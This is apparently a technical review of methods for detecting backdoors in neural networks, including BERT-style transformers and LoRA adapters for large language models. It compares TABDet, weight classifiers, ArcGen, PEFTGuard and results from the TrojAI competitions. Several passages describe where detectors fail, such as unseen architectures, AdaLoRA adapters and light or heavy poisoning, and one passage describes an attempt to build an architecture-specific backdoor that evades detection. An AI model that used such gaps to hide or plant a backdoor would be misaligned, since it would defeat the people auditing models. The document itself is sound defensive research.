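The confidence values are logarithms of probabilities, which makes strong failures stand out. In one example, the text is "Today is really a good day" and the trigger is "really". A clean model gives the correct answer, "positive", a probability of 0.9999, so the value is −0.0001. A backdoored model gives "positive" a probability of 0.0026, so the value is −5.94.

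Only a few of the 62,599 phrases are likely to set off a backdoor, and an average would hide them. TABDet therefore sorts the values for each recorded output and keeps a set of quantiles, closely spaced at the two extremes. It also counts how many values fall into each of a series of ranges. A sentence classifier has 32 recorded outputs per phrase, a question-answering model has 96, and a model that labels names in text has 228, so TABDet uses a second round of quantiles to reduce every model to a table of the same size. The overall AUC was 0.94 with the full method, compared with 0.59 with plain averages.

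Lyu and colleagues trained TABDet on 210 models from TrojAI round 9 and tested it on another 210 from the same round. Both sets contained RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA models for all three tasks.

| Task | Test models | AUC, trained on one task | AUC, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 68 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Question answering | 96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Labelling names | 46 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

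The gain for sentence classification could partly be luck, since there were only 68 models. The scores for labelling names leave out one kind of trigger because it is hard to activate. Even so, TABDet is good evidence that a classifier trained on model outputs can work on pretrained transformers when its training set includes the same architectures.

### AttenTD is a fixed rule

Lyu's earlier detector, AttenTD, is based on a comparison of many clean and backdoored BERT models, but it applies a fixed rule to each suspect model instead of a classifier trained on a collection of models.

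AttenTD inserts 5,486 neutral words, one at a time, into 80 clean film-review texts. It keeps any word that changes the classification of 90% of them, and also builds phrases from the five words with the strongest effect. It then looks for attention heads that normally focus on one token and shift to the inserted word or phrase. A head counts as focused if, in enough texts, more than a set share of tokens give their highest attention to the same token. Lyu and colleagues set these thresholds at 15 texts and 40% of tokens for three of the datasets, and lowered them to 4 texts and 15% for SST-2, whose sentences are much shorter.

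They also tested whether these heads cause the misclassification. Switching off all the heads that shifted raised the accuracy on triggered texts by 22 to 32 percentage points. Almost all of these texts had been misclassified before, so the heads clearly contribute to the backdoor, but most of its effect remains without them. A detector that relies only on these heads could miss backdoors that work in other ways. When AttenTD scored only 0.60 on round 9, its developers blamed noise in the attention signal and the method's heavy computation.

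### Reading the weights

A detector can also use the suspect model's weights as features, without running the model. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, found that backdoored models don't generally have larger weights, even though they have to react strongly to a small trigger. In one TrojAI round, the average size of the weights was useless for telling backdoored models from clean ones. But a random forest given the size of each layer's weights separately reached 64% accuracy, so the weights did contain some information about the backdoor.

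Classifiers trained on enough examples can do much better. *MLDS* (2021) trained classifiers on raw weights, using 800 normal and 800 backdoored networks for each of five kinds of network. Most of the classifiers were highly accurate on four of the five kinds.

Langosco, Alex and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models*, trained a neural network to detect backdoors from another network's weights, using about 4,000 clean and backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers. Its accuracy was above 99% when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers, and it had some success with other triggers. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, extracted a smaller set of features from the weights and trained a classifier on them. They tested the method on image classification and object detection.

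Huster and colleagues wanted to know whether a much simpler classifier would be enough. They treat every weight as a feature and use logistic regression, which gives each feature a coefficient and adds up the results, as in the worked example. A model can have hundreds of millions of weights, so most of the method consists of preparing and discarding features:

1. Subtract the weights of the pretrained model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, which leaves only the changes made by later training.
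2. Divide each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) by its standard deviation, so that all models are on a similar scale.
3. Train a small classifier on each tensor separately, and keep the 25 tensors that work best on held-out models.
4. Within those tensors, treat each weight as a detector in its own right and compute its AUC. Keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
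5. Train the final classifier on these 1,000 weights.

Each architecture needs its own classifier, because the weights of two models must correspond one to one. The method generally needs about 50 labelled models to work well. With only a few dozen models, some of the millions of weights will separate the clean models from the backdoored ones by chance, which probably explains why the method works less well on smaller collections.

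Even networks with the same architecture can have weights that are hard to compare, because networks trained from different random starting points can store similar features in different places. If two units in a hidden layer swap places, along with all their connections, the weights change order but the network computes exactly the same function. Huster and colleagues deal with this by sorting the weights in each tensor, so the lists (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8). Sorting removes the effect of the order but also loses each weight's position.

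Sorting helped greatly with models trained from scratch. In a 2022 competition, it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for classifiers of handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that classify traffic signs. Fine-tuned models start from the same pretrained weights and mostly stay aligned, so sorting tends to make detection worse. On the question-answering models of TrojAI round 15, it lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. Without sorting, leaving out the subtraction step lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.90.

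### How closely the test models matched the training models

In all the tests below, the training and test models had the same tasks.

| Detector | Training models | Test models | Architectures in both sets | Test triggers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD, film reviews | 4,096 | 512 | One convolutional network | New, similar kind | AUC 0.89 |
| Universal Litmus Patterns, images | 800–1,000 per dataset | 200–1,000 per dataset | One convolutional network per test | New, same size | AUC 0.90–1.00 |
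| TABDet, round 9 | 210 | 210 | Three transformers | Similar kinds | AUC 0.94 |
| Linear weights, round 15 | 120 | NIST's sealed set | Three pretrained language models | Similar kinds | AUC 0.97 |
| Linear weights, round 9 | Original training and test sets combined | Holdout set | Three transformers | Similar kinds | Average AUC 0.77 |

These are favourable conditions. A defender who downloads a model from a public repository may not know what kind of trigger to expect and may not have dozens of labelled models with the same architecture. In TrojAI round 13, an object-detection round whose training and test models had different triggers and distributions, the AUC of Huster and colleagues' method fell to 0.52. The best competing entry used a form of trigger inversion and scored 0.93.

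### Do these classifiers work on large transformers?

In the PICCOLO paper, Liu and colleagues say that they and a few other TrojAI teams found it hard to train a good meta-classifier on large transformers, but they give no figures. The 0.97 on round 15 seems to contradict this, and *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) names meta-classifiers and trigger inversion as the best performers in recent competitions.

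Part of the disagreement is about which features the detectors use. Liu and colleagues make their comment while discussing MNTD, which uses a model's outputs on learned queries. The poor results of Universal Litmus Patterns on BERT suggest that such queries do work poorly on transformers. Linear weight classification uses the model's weights instead of queries.

The models also differed. PICCOLO dealt with models from TrojAI rounds 5 to 7. In round 5, the backdoors were in recurrent layers above an unchanged transformer. Subtracting the pretrained weights would have left nothing useful in the transformer, and the recurrent layers had no pretrained version to subtract. Huster and colleagues used later language rounds, in which the testers fine-tuned models from common pretrained starting points. Subtracting pretrained weights suits those models much better.

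The number of labelled models probably matters at least as much. Round 6 had only 48 training models, 24 for each of two architectures, although teams could have added models from round 5. For their main results, Huster and colleagues chose rounds with at least 40 training models per architecture. Round 9 had only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of their classifiers did poorly on it. After they added the models from the test set, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6, but the average was still only 0.77. On question answering, the method did worse on RoBERTa than on the simpler ELECTRA and DistilBERT models. Huster and colleagues suggest that a backdoor can change the weights less visibly in a model with more spare capacity. That would support the PICCOLO team's view that backdoors are harder to detect in large transformers, at least for detectors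 that use the weights.

Round 5 had many training models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a trained classifier could easily do well there. They discount such results because many triggers appeared in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could learn to recognise those particular triggers. This is a fair objection to using round 5 scores as evidence about new attacks.

TABDet is the best evidence that transformers themselves don't prevent detection. It did well on round 9 with the same 210 training models that were too few for the linear method. Its features have the same form for every architecture and task, so it could train one classifier on all 210 models instead of nine classifiers on about 23 each. The two methods were tested on different models, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with the linear method having too little data.

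### Moving the cost and the dependence on architecture

T-Miner does most of its computation after it receives a suspect model, while MNTD does almost all of it beforehand. For handwritten digits, MNTD took about 14 hours on one graphics card to train 4,096 shadow models, at 12 seconds each, and a meta-classifier, which took 125 seconds. Checking a suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with about 14 minutes for T-Miner on its developers' text models.

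Preparation would take far longer with transformers. If each shadow model took ten minutes to train, 4,096 of them would take 28 days. In that time, T-Miner could check about 820 models at the 50 minutes per transformer that PICCOLO reported. Training fifty labelled models for a linear weight classifier would take only about eight hours, but the defender would need another fifty for each new architecture. TrojAI participants avoided much of this work because the programme supplied the models.

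TABDet still requires a lot of computation for each suspect model, because testing 62,599 phrases with 16 texts each means running the model on about a million inputs.

A detector trained on a collection of models depends on the architectures in that collection, whereas T-Miner depends on architecture through its generator. A linear weight classifier can't score a model whose weight tensors differ in shape from those in its training collection. MNTD's text queries must match the model's embedding size, so queries tuned for a network with 300 numbers per word can't be used on BERT, which has 768 per token. TABDet only inserts text and reads the output scores, so it can run on almost any text model, but its classifier may be wrong if an unfamiliar architecture produces a different pattern of scores.

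## Experiments that hold out an architecture

A detector trained on a collection of models may fail on architectures missing from that collection. The direct way to check is to train it on some architectures and score it on others. *ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this with 16,896 image classifiers. MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns often fell to near chance on unseen architectures, while the team's own detector, ArcGen, saw its performance drop much less. Several newer detectors check adapters, which are small weight updates added to large language models. Their developers report near-perfect accuracy on several model families, but they trained a separate detector for each family.

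### Road-sign classifiers

Yang and colleagues divided each dataset between an imaginary attacker, who got 55% of the training images, and a defender, who got the rest. The defender trained 256 clean and 256 backdoored models for each of three architectures: a simple convolutional network (CNN), SENet18 and ResNet18. All three detectors were trained on these 1,536 models and then scored the attacker's models. Those included MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, three compact architectures that the defender had never used.

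The table gives the AUC for road-sign classifiers in which a small patch triggers the backdoor.

| Architecture | In the training collection? | MNTD | Universal Litmus Patterns | ArcGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| SENet18 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| ResNet18 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| MobileNetV2 | No | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | No | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
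| EfficientNetB0 | No | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

The team repeated the test on handwritten digits and small photographs, and with a second attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. MNTD's average AUC across the three datasets and both attacks falls from 0.84 on seen architectures to 0.61 on unseen ones. The average for Universal Litmus Patterns falls from 0.74 to 0.55, and ArcGen's falls from 0.95 to 0.84.

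In another of the team's runs on road signs, the defender's collection also included MobileNetV2 models, and MNTD's AUC on MobileNetV2 rose from 0.57 to 0.87. The only other difference was that the collection was a third larger. This result makes it unlikely that the three unseen networks are just harder to judge, whatever the training collection contains.

These are tests of rival methods, and the older detectors did worse than their developers had reported, even on some seen architectures. MNTD, for example, scored about 0.69 on seen architectures with the patch attack on the small photographs. The absolute scores may therefore somewhat understate how well MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns work. The drop from seen to unseen architectures is more trustworthy, because it compares each detector with itself.

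### Outputs depend on architecture as well as backdoors

MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns both classify a model by its outputs on a fixed set of tuned queries. Yang and colleagues argue that these outputs depend on the architecture as well as on any backdoor. Networks with different architectures learn different things from the same images, so they respond differently to unusual inputs such as the tuned queries. A detector trained on three architectures learns how a backdoor changes the outputs of those three, but a model with a fourth architecture may produce outputs unlike any the detector saw in training.

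The team plotted the features on two-dimensional maps that place similar models close together. With both older detectors, models grouped by architecture, and the unseen architectures lay apart from the seen ones. Such maps can distort distances, so they are only suggestive. Training ArcGen to hide the architecture greatly improved its results on unseen networks, which is better evidence.

An AUC near 0.5 means that the detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones only about half the time, so choosing a new threshold for each architecture wouldn't help. A new threshold would help if the change of architecture raised every MobileNetV2 model's score by the same amount, because that would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. An AUC of 0.32, as for Universal Litmus Patterns on EfficientNetB0, means that the detector tends to rank clean models above backdoored ones.

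### How ArcGen hides the architecture

ArcGen keeps the basic design of MNTD, with tuned queries and a small classifier, and adds four things:

1. **Alignment layers.** A small two-layer network converts the suspect model's outputs into a new list of features of the same length, and the detector sees only these features.
2. **An architecture discriminator.** Another small network tries to guess each training model's architecture from its features. ArcGen adjusts the queries and alignment layers to make that guess fail.
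3. **Matched backdoors.** The defender plants the same backdoor, with the same trigger and target class, in a model of each architecture. ArcGen then pulls the features of these models together.
4. **Architecture randomisation.** During training, ArcGen sets a random selection of each model's weights to zero, as a cheap imitation of networks it has never seen. Zeroing too many would damage the model's accuracy and its backdoor, so a setting controls the share.

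The queries and alignment layers together form the feature extractor. For most of the training, the extractor minimises

L = L_detect − λ · L_arch

where L_detect is the usual loss for calling a clean model backdoored or the reverse, and L_arch is the discriminator's cross-entropy in guessing the architecture. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1. The discriminator is trying to lower L_arch while the extractor is trying to raise it, so the two networks compete.

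Suppose the discriminator gives the correct architecture a probability of 90% with one set of features. Then L_arch is 0.11, and if L_detect is 0.20, the extractor's loss is 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09. With another set, the discriminator gives each of three architectures the same probability, so L_arch is ln 3, or 1.10. Even if L_detect is slightly worse, at 0.30, the extractor's loss is −0.80. Training therefore moves the extractor towards the second set. It doesn't lead the extractor to discard all information, because that would raise L_detect.

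Every fifth pass through the collection, ArcGen also reduces the loss for matched backdoors. For each group of n models that share a backdoor, this loss is

L_match = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the features of two models and the sum covers every ordered pair. The loss is zero when all the feature lists in the group point in the same direction. The discriminator makes whole architectures hard to tell apart, whereas this term compares individual models and applies only to backdoored ones.

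### Which parts matter

Yang and colleagues removed the parts of ArcGen in turn and repeated the road-sign test with the patch attack.

| Version | All six architectures | MobileNetV2 | ShuffleNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| No matched-backdoor loss | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| No discriminator loss | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Neither of these losses | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
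| No randomisation | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| No alignment layers | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With both alignment losses removed, ArcGen does no better than MNTD on unseen architectures. Adding back one of the losses restores most of the gain, so the two seem to have largely the same effect. This is good evidence for the team's diagnosis, since both losses work by removing differences between architectures.

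The last row, for the detector without alignment layers, is harder to interpret. The AUC was 0.51 even on the simple CNN, which was in the training collection. The team had moved these layers into the detector, so the discriminator worked directly on the models' raw outputs, and training did not converge. Adversarial training therefore seems to need trainable layers between the models' outputs and the discriminator, but this result doesn't show how much those layers would help by themselves.

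An attacker might try to defeat ArcGen with a backdoor that behaves differently in each architecture. Yang and colleagues tested this by training five sets of models with an extra loss that pushed apart ArcGen's features for different architectures. The models kept their accuracy on clean images, but their attack success rate stayed near zero. They conclude that most backdoor features are shared across architectures. That may be right, but a badly balanced loss could also have prevented the models from learning the backdoor, and five sets are a small sample.

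### The size of the improvement

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of "up to 42.5%" on unseen architectures. This matches the largest gain over MNTD on the three smaller datasets, which was 42.5 percentage points. On MobileNetV2 road-sign classifiers with the blended trigger, MNTD had an AUC of 0.5455 and ArcGen had 0.9705. Over all 18 combinations of unseen architecture, dataset and attack, the average gain was about 23 points, and the smallest was less than half a point.

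Some of the remaining gaps are large. On road signs, ArcGen's AUC for EfficientNetB0 was only 0.62 with the patch and 0.57 with the blended trigger. Yang and colleagues call this an isolated case, because EfficientNetB0 scored between 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two datasets. But their tests with different training collections suggest that the low scores were partly due to the choice of architectures.

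| Architectures in the training collection | ArcGen on ShuffleNetV2 | ArcGen on EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple CNN, SENet18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Simple CNN, MobileNetV2, ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Simple CNN, SENet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| MobileNetV2, SENet18, ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
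| Simple CNN, SENet18, ResNet18, MobileNetV2 | 0.92 | 0.73 |

Every collection with MobileNetV2 gave better results on both unseen networks than either collection without it. This makes sense because EfficientNetB0 uses building blocks much like MobileNetV2's. An unseen architecture can closely resemble a seen one or differ greatly from it, and a single held-out test can't cover both cases.

Adding architectures didn't always help. Adding the simple CNN to the best collection lowered the AUC on EfficientNetB0 from 0.90 to 0.73. Yang and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A defender can't yet tell in advance which architectures will help in a training collection.

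ArcGen also works only for a fixed number of classes. A detector trained on road-sign classifiers, which have 43 classes, can't score a digit classifier, which has ten. The defender would have to build a new collection of models for each number of classes, and the team's collection for one dataset took about 48 hours on eight graphics cards.

### Vision transformers

All the networks so far were convolutional. In another test, which used photographs from ten ImageNet classes, Yang and colleagues trained ArcGen on 64 clean and 64 backdoored models each of ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. They then tested it on three sizes of vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them with attention. With the patch trigger, ArcGen's AUCs were 0.81, 0.80 and 0.88. A detector trained only on convolutional networks can therefore find backdoors in transformers, at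 least for images.

ArcGen's advantage was smaller in this test because MNTD also did fairly well, with an AUC between 0.73 and 0.88 across the eight architectures. MNTD therefore does not always perform near chance on new architectures, although it did on road signs.

The team also tested the case where the defender doesn't know what the suspect model classifies. They trained ArcGen on one set of ten ImageNet classes and tested it on models for ten other classes. With the patch trigger, the AUC on the vision transformers fell to between 0.73 and 0.81.

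A detector that needs no training collection can still depend heavily on the architecture. Yang and colleagues also tested MM-BD, which, like T-Miner, uses no labelled models. It applies a fixed rule that checks for a class whose score can rise unusually far above the others. On road signs, it scored 0.95 on SENet18 but only 0.49 on EfficientNetB0. On the three vision transformers, it scored between 0.47 and 0.53.

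### Detectors for adapters

Fine-tuning a large language model in full can change billions of weights. Many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead, which leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds an update to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together contain 131,072 numbers, while the full matrix contains about 16.8 million. The pairs for all the updated matrices make up the adapter, a small file that people share on sites such as Hugging Face. A defender who already trusts the base model needs to check only the adapter.

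*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) computes 20 statistics from an adapter without running the model, five for the update to each of four attention matrices in one layer. Most of these come from the update's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions. The team expected a backdoor to concentrate the update in a few directions, because the model has to learn only a simple link between a trigger and a response.

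The five statistics are the largest singular value, its share of the sum of all the singular values, the entropy of all the shares, the overall size of the update, and the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are unusually large. For example, two invented updates with singular values of (8, 1, 1) and (4, 3, 3) have largest shares of 0.8 and 0.4 and entropies of 0.64 and 1.09. The first update is more concentrated and so, on this hypothesis, more suspicious.

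The team trained a separate logistic regression on the 20 numbers for each of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each detector classified every test adapter correctly. The team describes this as validation across architectures, but it only shows that the method works when a detector is trained for each model, not that one trained on Llama and Qwen adapters would work on Gemma. With 50 backdoored test adapters per model, a perfect score is also compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6%.

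The same paper contains evidence that such a transfer would be difficult. The most useful statistic was the largest share for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also note that a high value of the same statistic can suggest a backdoor in one model and a clean adapter in another. In a comparison of 2,104 adapters, the base model affected the statistics more than a backdoor did, and the team concludes that the signal is "not architecture-invariant".

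*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) uses an adapter's weight updates instead of summary statistics. Its detector is a small convolutional network that takes as input the updates to two attention matrices in every layer, which for Llama-2-7B is more than a billion numbers per adapter. Accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% on seven base models, including RoBERTa, Flan-T5 and three Llama models.

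PEFTGuard requires a new classifier whenever the input size changes, so these results also come from training and testing on the same base model. Sun and colleagues report that detection remained strong when they shrank the inputs from different models to a common size, but they give no figures and leave unfamiliar language models to future work. Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, both among the seven, have the same number of layers and attention matrices of the same size, so they could have trained a classifier on one and tested it on the other without shrinking the inputs.

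Retraining a detector takes fairly little labelled data. PEFTGuard reached 97% accuracy on Llama-2-7B with 100 training adapters. A defender who can produce that many for each new base model may not need a detector that transfers.

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) calculate spectral statistics for each attention head in every layer. They say a realistic detector should handle unfamiliar architectures, but their results for five base models all come from adapters like those in the training set. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of an update's size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only base model in that test. In the experiments of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, overall size was the weakest of the five statistics, with an average AUC of about 0.6 for each model. So an update's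 size can be a perfect signal in one setting and almost no use in another, though the two studies also differed in their attacks and training methods.

| Detector | Base models tested | Result with the same base model in training and testing | Tested on a base model left out of training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 spectral statistics (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 3 | 100% accuracy | No |
| PEFTGuard (Sun and colleagues) | 7 | 98.3–100% accuracy | No |
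| Z-PEFT (Pitzalis and colleagues) | 5 | AUC 0.991–1.000 | No |
| Size of the update (*Token-Level Generalization*) | 1 | Perfect separation | No |

### A smaller change that reversed the ranking

Two of these teams held out a type of adapter but kept the base model the same. Most variants of LoRA are similar enough for a detector to transfer between them. PEFTGuard, trained on ordinary LoRA adapters for Llama-2-7B, was at least 99% accurate on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA adapters.

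AdaLoRA differs more, because it adjusts the rank of each update during training. On AdaLoRA adapters, the same PEFTGuard classifier had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0.000, meaning that every backdoored adapter scored lower than every clean one. When Pitzalis and colleagues left AdaLoRA out of Z-PEFT's training, they found a similar reversal, with an AUC of 0.26.

The backdoors made a detectable difference to the AdaLoRA weights, since PEFTGuard was 100% accurate when trained on AdaLoRA adapters. The detector trained without them tended to score clean AdaLoRA adapters as more likely to be backdoored than the backdoored ones. A defender with a few labelled AdaLoRA adapters could notice this and reverse the scores, but a defender without any could not tell that the scores were wrong. A new base model changes the weights at least as much as a new adapter method does, so the near-perfect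 results in the table give little reason to trust these detectors on an unfamiliar model.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, found a similar problem without a trained detector. A language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights of Gemma 3 270M. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models after full fine-tuning, but none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When it instead read a summary of how each fine-tuned model's outputs had changed, it flagged 41 of the 48 adapters. The adapters' backdoors were therefore detectable, but not from the weight summary, which Bulut had designed for full fine-tuning.

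### From images to text

ArcGen's results are all for images. Applying them to BERT or GPT is an inference, although there is some evidence that text features also shift with architecture.

García Soto, Chen and Koushanfar (2022), in *PerD*, tested a backdoor detector on models from TrojAI round 9. The detector inserts a meaningless token into many clean texts and records how much the suspect model's confidence changes. A histogram of these changes is the model's feature vector. They compared a single classifier covering RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA with a separate classifier for each architecture.

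| Task | One classifier for all three architectures (AUC) | Separate classifiers (average AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Labelling names | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Question answering | 0.98 | 0.90 |

These scores come from cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set. The single classifier should have had an advantage because it had three times as many training models, but it did worse on labelling names, which suggests that differences between architectures hurt its performance. On question answering, the histograms looked similar for all three architectures, and combining them helped. There were only 54 to 96 models per task, and the experiment can't measure performance on an unseen architecture because every architecture was in the training set.

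ArcGen would also need changes to work on text. It sends the same tuned queries to every model, which is easy with images because networks of different designs can accept the same pixels. MNTD's text queries can't be shared this way because they are tied to one embedding space. A text version of ArcGen could use ordinary sentences as queries, as TABDet does, and apply the alignment layers and losses to the resulting scores, but it would lose the benefit of tuning the queries, which was substantial for both MNTD and Universal Litmus Patterns.

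A more basic obstacle for the linear weight classifier of Huster and colleagues is that models with different architectures have no matching list of weights. An alignment layer could not be used until someone found a common representation for them.

A first held-out test on text could use the existing models in TrojAI round 9, which cover three transformer architectures for each task. The features that TABDet and PerD use have the same form for all three. Someone could train either detector on RoBERTa and DistilBERT models, score it on ELECTRA models, and then repeat the test with each of the other two architectures held out.

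## Sealed competitions, unfamiliar attacks and language models in use

Many of the results come from tests in which a detector's developers also chose the suspect models. TrojAI's sealed test sets removed that choice. Other researchers have since tested detectors on attacks that the developers hadn't planned for and on models that people download and use. Detectors often did worse under these conditions, even on architectures they had handled well before.

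### Running old detectors on new rounds

Reese and colleagues checked whether TrojAI detectors worked only on the round they were built for. They ran the entries from each of three image-classification rounds (2, 3 and 4) on the models from the other two. One team's round 3 detectors did well on that round but poorly on the others. Another team's round 4 detectors did well only on round 4. A team that included Purdue and Rutgers, the universities behind PICCOLO, improved over time. Its round 2 detectors did poorly on round 4, but some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and fairly well on round 3.

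These comparisons use cross-entropy, which also depends on a detector's confidence, so some detectors may have ranked models from another round better than their scores suggest.

The testers also looked for overfitting, where a detector memorises its training models. In round 4, three early entries from the Purdue and Rutgers team did very well on the training models and poorly on both sealed sets. The next entry did worse on the training models but much better on the sealed sets, and met the round's target. The testers found little sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the leaderboard, since scores on the leaderboard set were not much better than those on the second sealed set.

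Combining detectors sometimes helped. In both rounds where the testers tried it, random forests that used several teams' detectors beat forests that used only one team's, which suggests that the teams' detectors made partly different mistakes. Other ways of combining detectors overfitted. With one method, cross-entropy changed by an average of 60% between the two sealed sets, compared with 13% for the best individual detectors.

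### Shared triggers in round 5

Sealing a test set doesn't help if its models are too similar to the training models. Liu and colleagues found many of the same triggers in both the training and test sets for round 5. If 20 of the training models have the trigger "immensity", for example, a population-trained detector can learn what that trigger does to a network and recognise it in a test model, but that won't help it detect a backdoor with a new trigger.

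T-Miner can't benefit from this overlap because it doesn't learn from labelled models, so any comparison with it on Round 5 favours population-trained detectors. Reese and colleagues left the round out of their detailed analysis because teams solved it immediately and some of its supposedly clean models had backdoors. They don't mention the shared triggers, which could help explain why teams solved it so quickly.

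### Familiar architectures in the text rounds

To find out which properties of a model make detection harder, Reese and colleagues took the better detectors from each round, usually those with an AUC of at least 0.85. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict from a model's properties whether the detector would judge that model correctly.

| Round | Task | Average AUC of these detectors | Their accuracy on different pretrained networks |
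|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Sentiment | 0.907 | DistilBERT 84.8%, others 89.7% |
| 7 | Labelling names | 0.896 | BERT 78.3%, others 86.8% |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.884 | Architecture had little effect |
| 9 | Three tasks | 0.880 | Architecture had little effect |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.935 | TinyRoBERTa 74.1%, MobileBERT 93.8%, third network about 82% |

They conclude overall that detectors are often insensitive to well-known architectures. The table only partly supports this, since the gap in round 15 was almost 20 percentage points. For round 6, they list architecture among the properties that made no difference, although accuracy was lower on DistilBERT. They probably mean the architecture of the LSTM or GRU classifier on top, because they list the pretrained network separately.

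The results also cover only selected detectors, and one that couldn't handle a round's architectures would probably have scored too low to be included. At least in rounds 6, 9 and 15, the teams also had labelled training models with the same architectures, so these results don't contradict the failures on unseen architectures in the ArcGen experiments. Reese and colleagues say that teams did not do well on newer architectures.

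The type of trigger often mattered more than the network. In round 7, the detectors correctly classified 47% of the models with one kind of word trigger and 90% of all other models. In round 9, they correctly classified 32% of the models with one kind of phrase trigger and 86% of the rest. Both gaps are much larger than any in the table, though the trigger may not explain all of the difference because the comparison groups include clean models.

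Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. They found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models when the defender had a reference set. The text rounds don't follow this pattern exactly. In round 8, detectors from ICSI, a computer science institute that worked on weight statistics, had an average AUC of 0.934, while those from the Purdue and Rutgers team, known mainly for trigger inversion, averaged 0.877. The Purdue and Rutgers detectors had the higher average in round 9 (0.891 to 0.858) and round 15 (0.987 to 0.918). Teams sometimes submitted several methods, so their averages are only a rough guide to which method is better.

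### Clean models that many detectors flag

The testers also looked for clean models that the best detectors from at least half of the teams misjudged. In most rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. The highest figures were in rounds 1 and 5, but round 5 had labelling errors, so some of its 36 such models may actually have had backdoors. Round 6 had 16 out of 240 (7%) and round 9 had 22 out of 216 (10%).

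The models that caused false alarms had often gone through stronger adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the model. In some rounds, many of them were also trained on the same dataset. In round 5, half were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of the round's 11 datasets. Reese and colleagues could not establish what caused the false alarms, and many models with the same properties didn't cause any.

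A second detector is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two detectors each wrongly flag 5% of clean models and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.25% of clean models. If they tend to be wrong about the same models, both could flag as many as 5%.

### The same architecture with different training

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and varied how intensively they trained the backdoored models on poisoned examples. "Light" training used fewer poisoned examples and smaller weight updates, and stopped once the trigger worked on 70% of inputs. "Heavy" training used larger updates and continued long after the backdoor worked. "Ordinary" training used typical values.

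The team tested PICCOLO, dynamic bound-scaling and a random forest that uses statistics of each layer's weights. The forest's training set had 100 labelled models made with typical settings for each task. On sentiment classifiers from TrojAI round 9, the three detectors detected 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored models, respectively.

The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught in some of the team's own tests. The first two networks are hate-speech classifiers with a sentence as the trigger. The Llama models are sentiment classifiers with a one-word trigger.

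| Network | Detector | Ordinary | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Base | PICCOLO | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| ELECTRA-Base | Dynamic bound-scaling | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| ELECTRA-Base | Weight statistics | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Dynamic bound-scaling | 44% | 21% | 47% |
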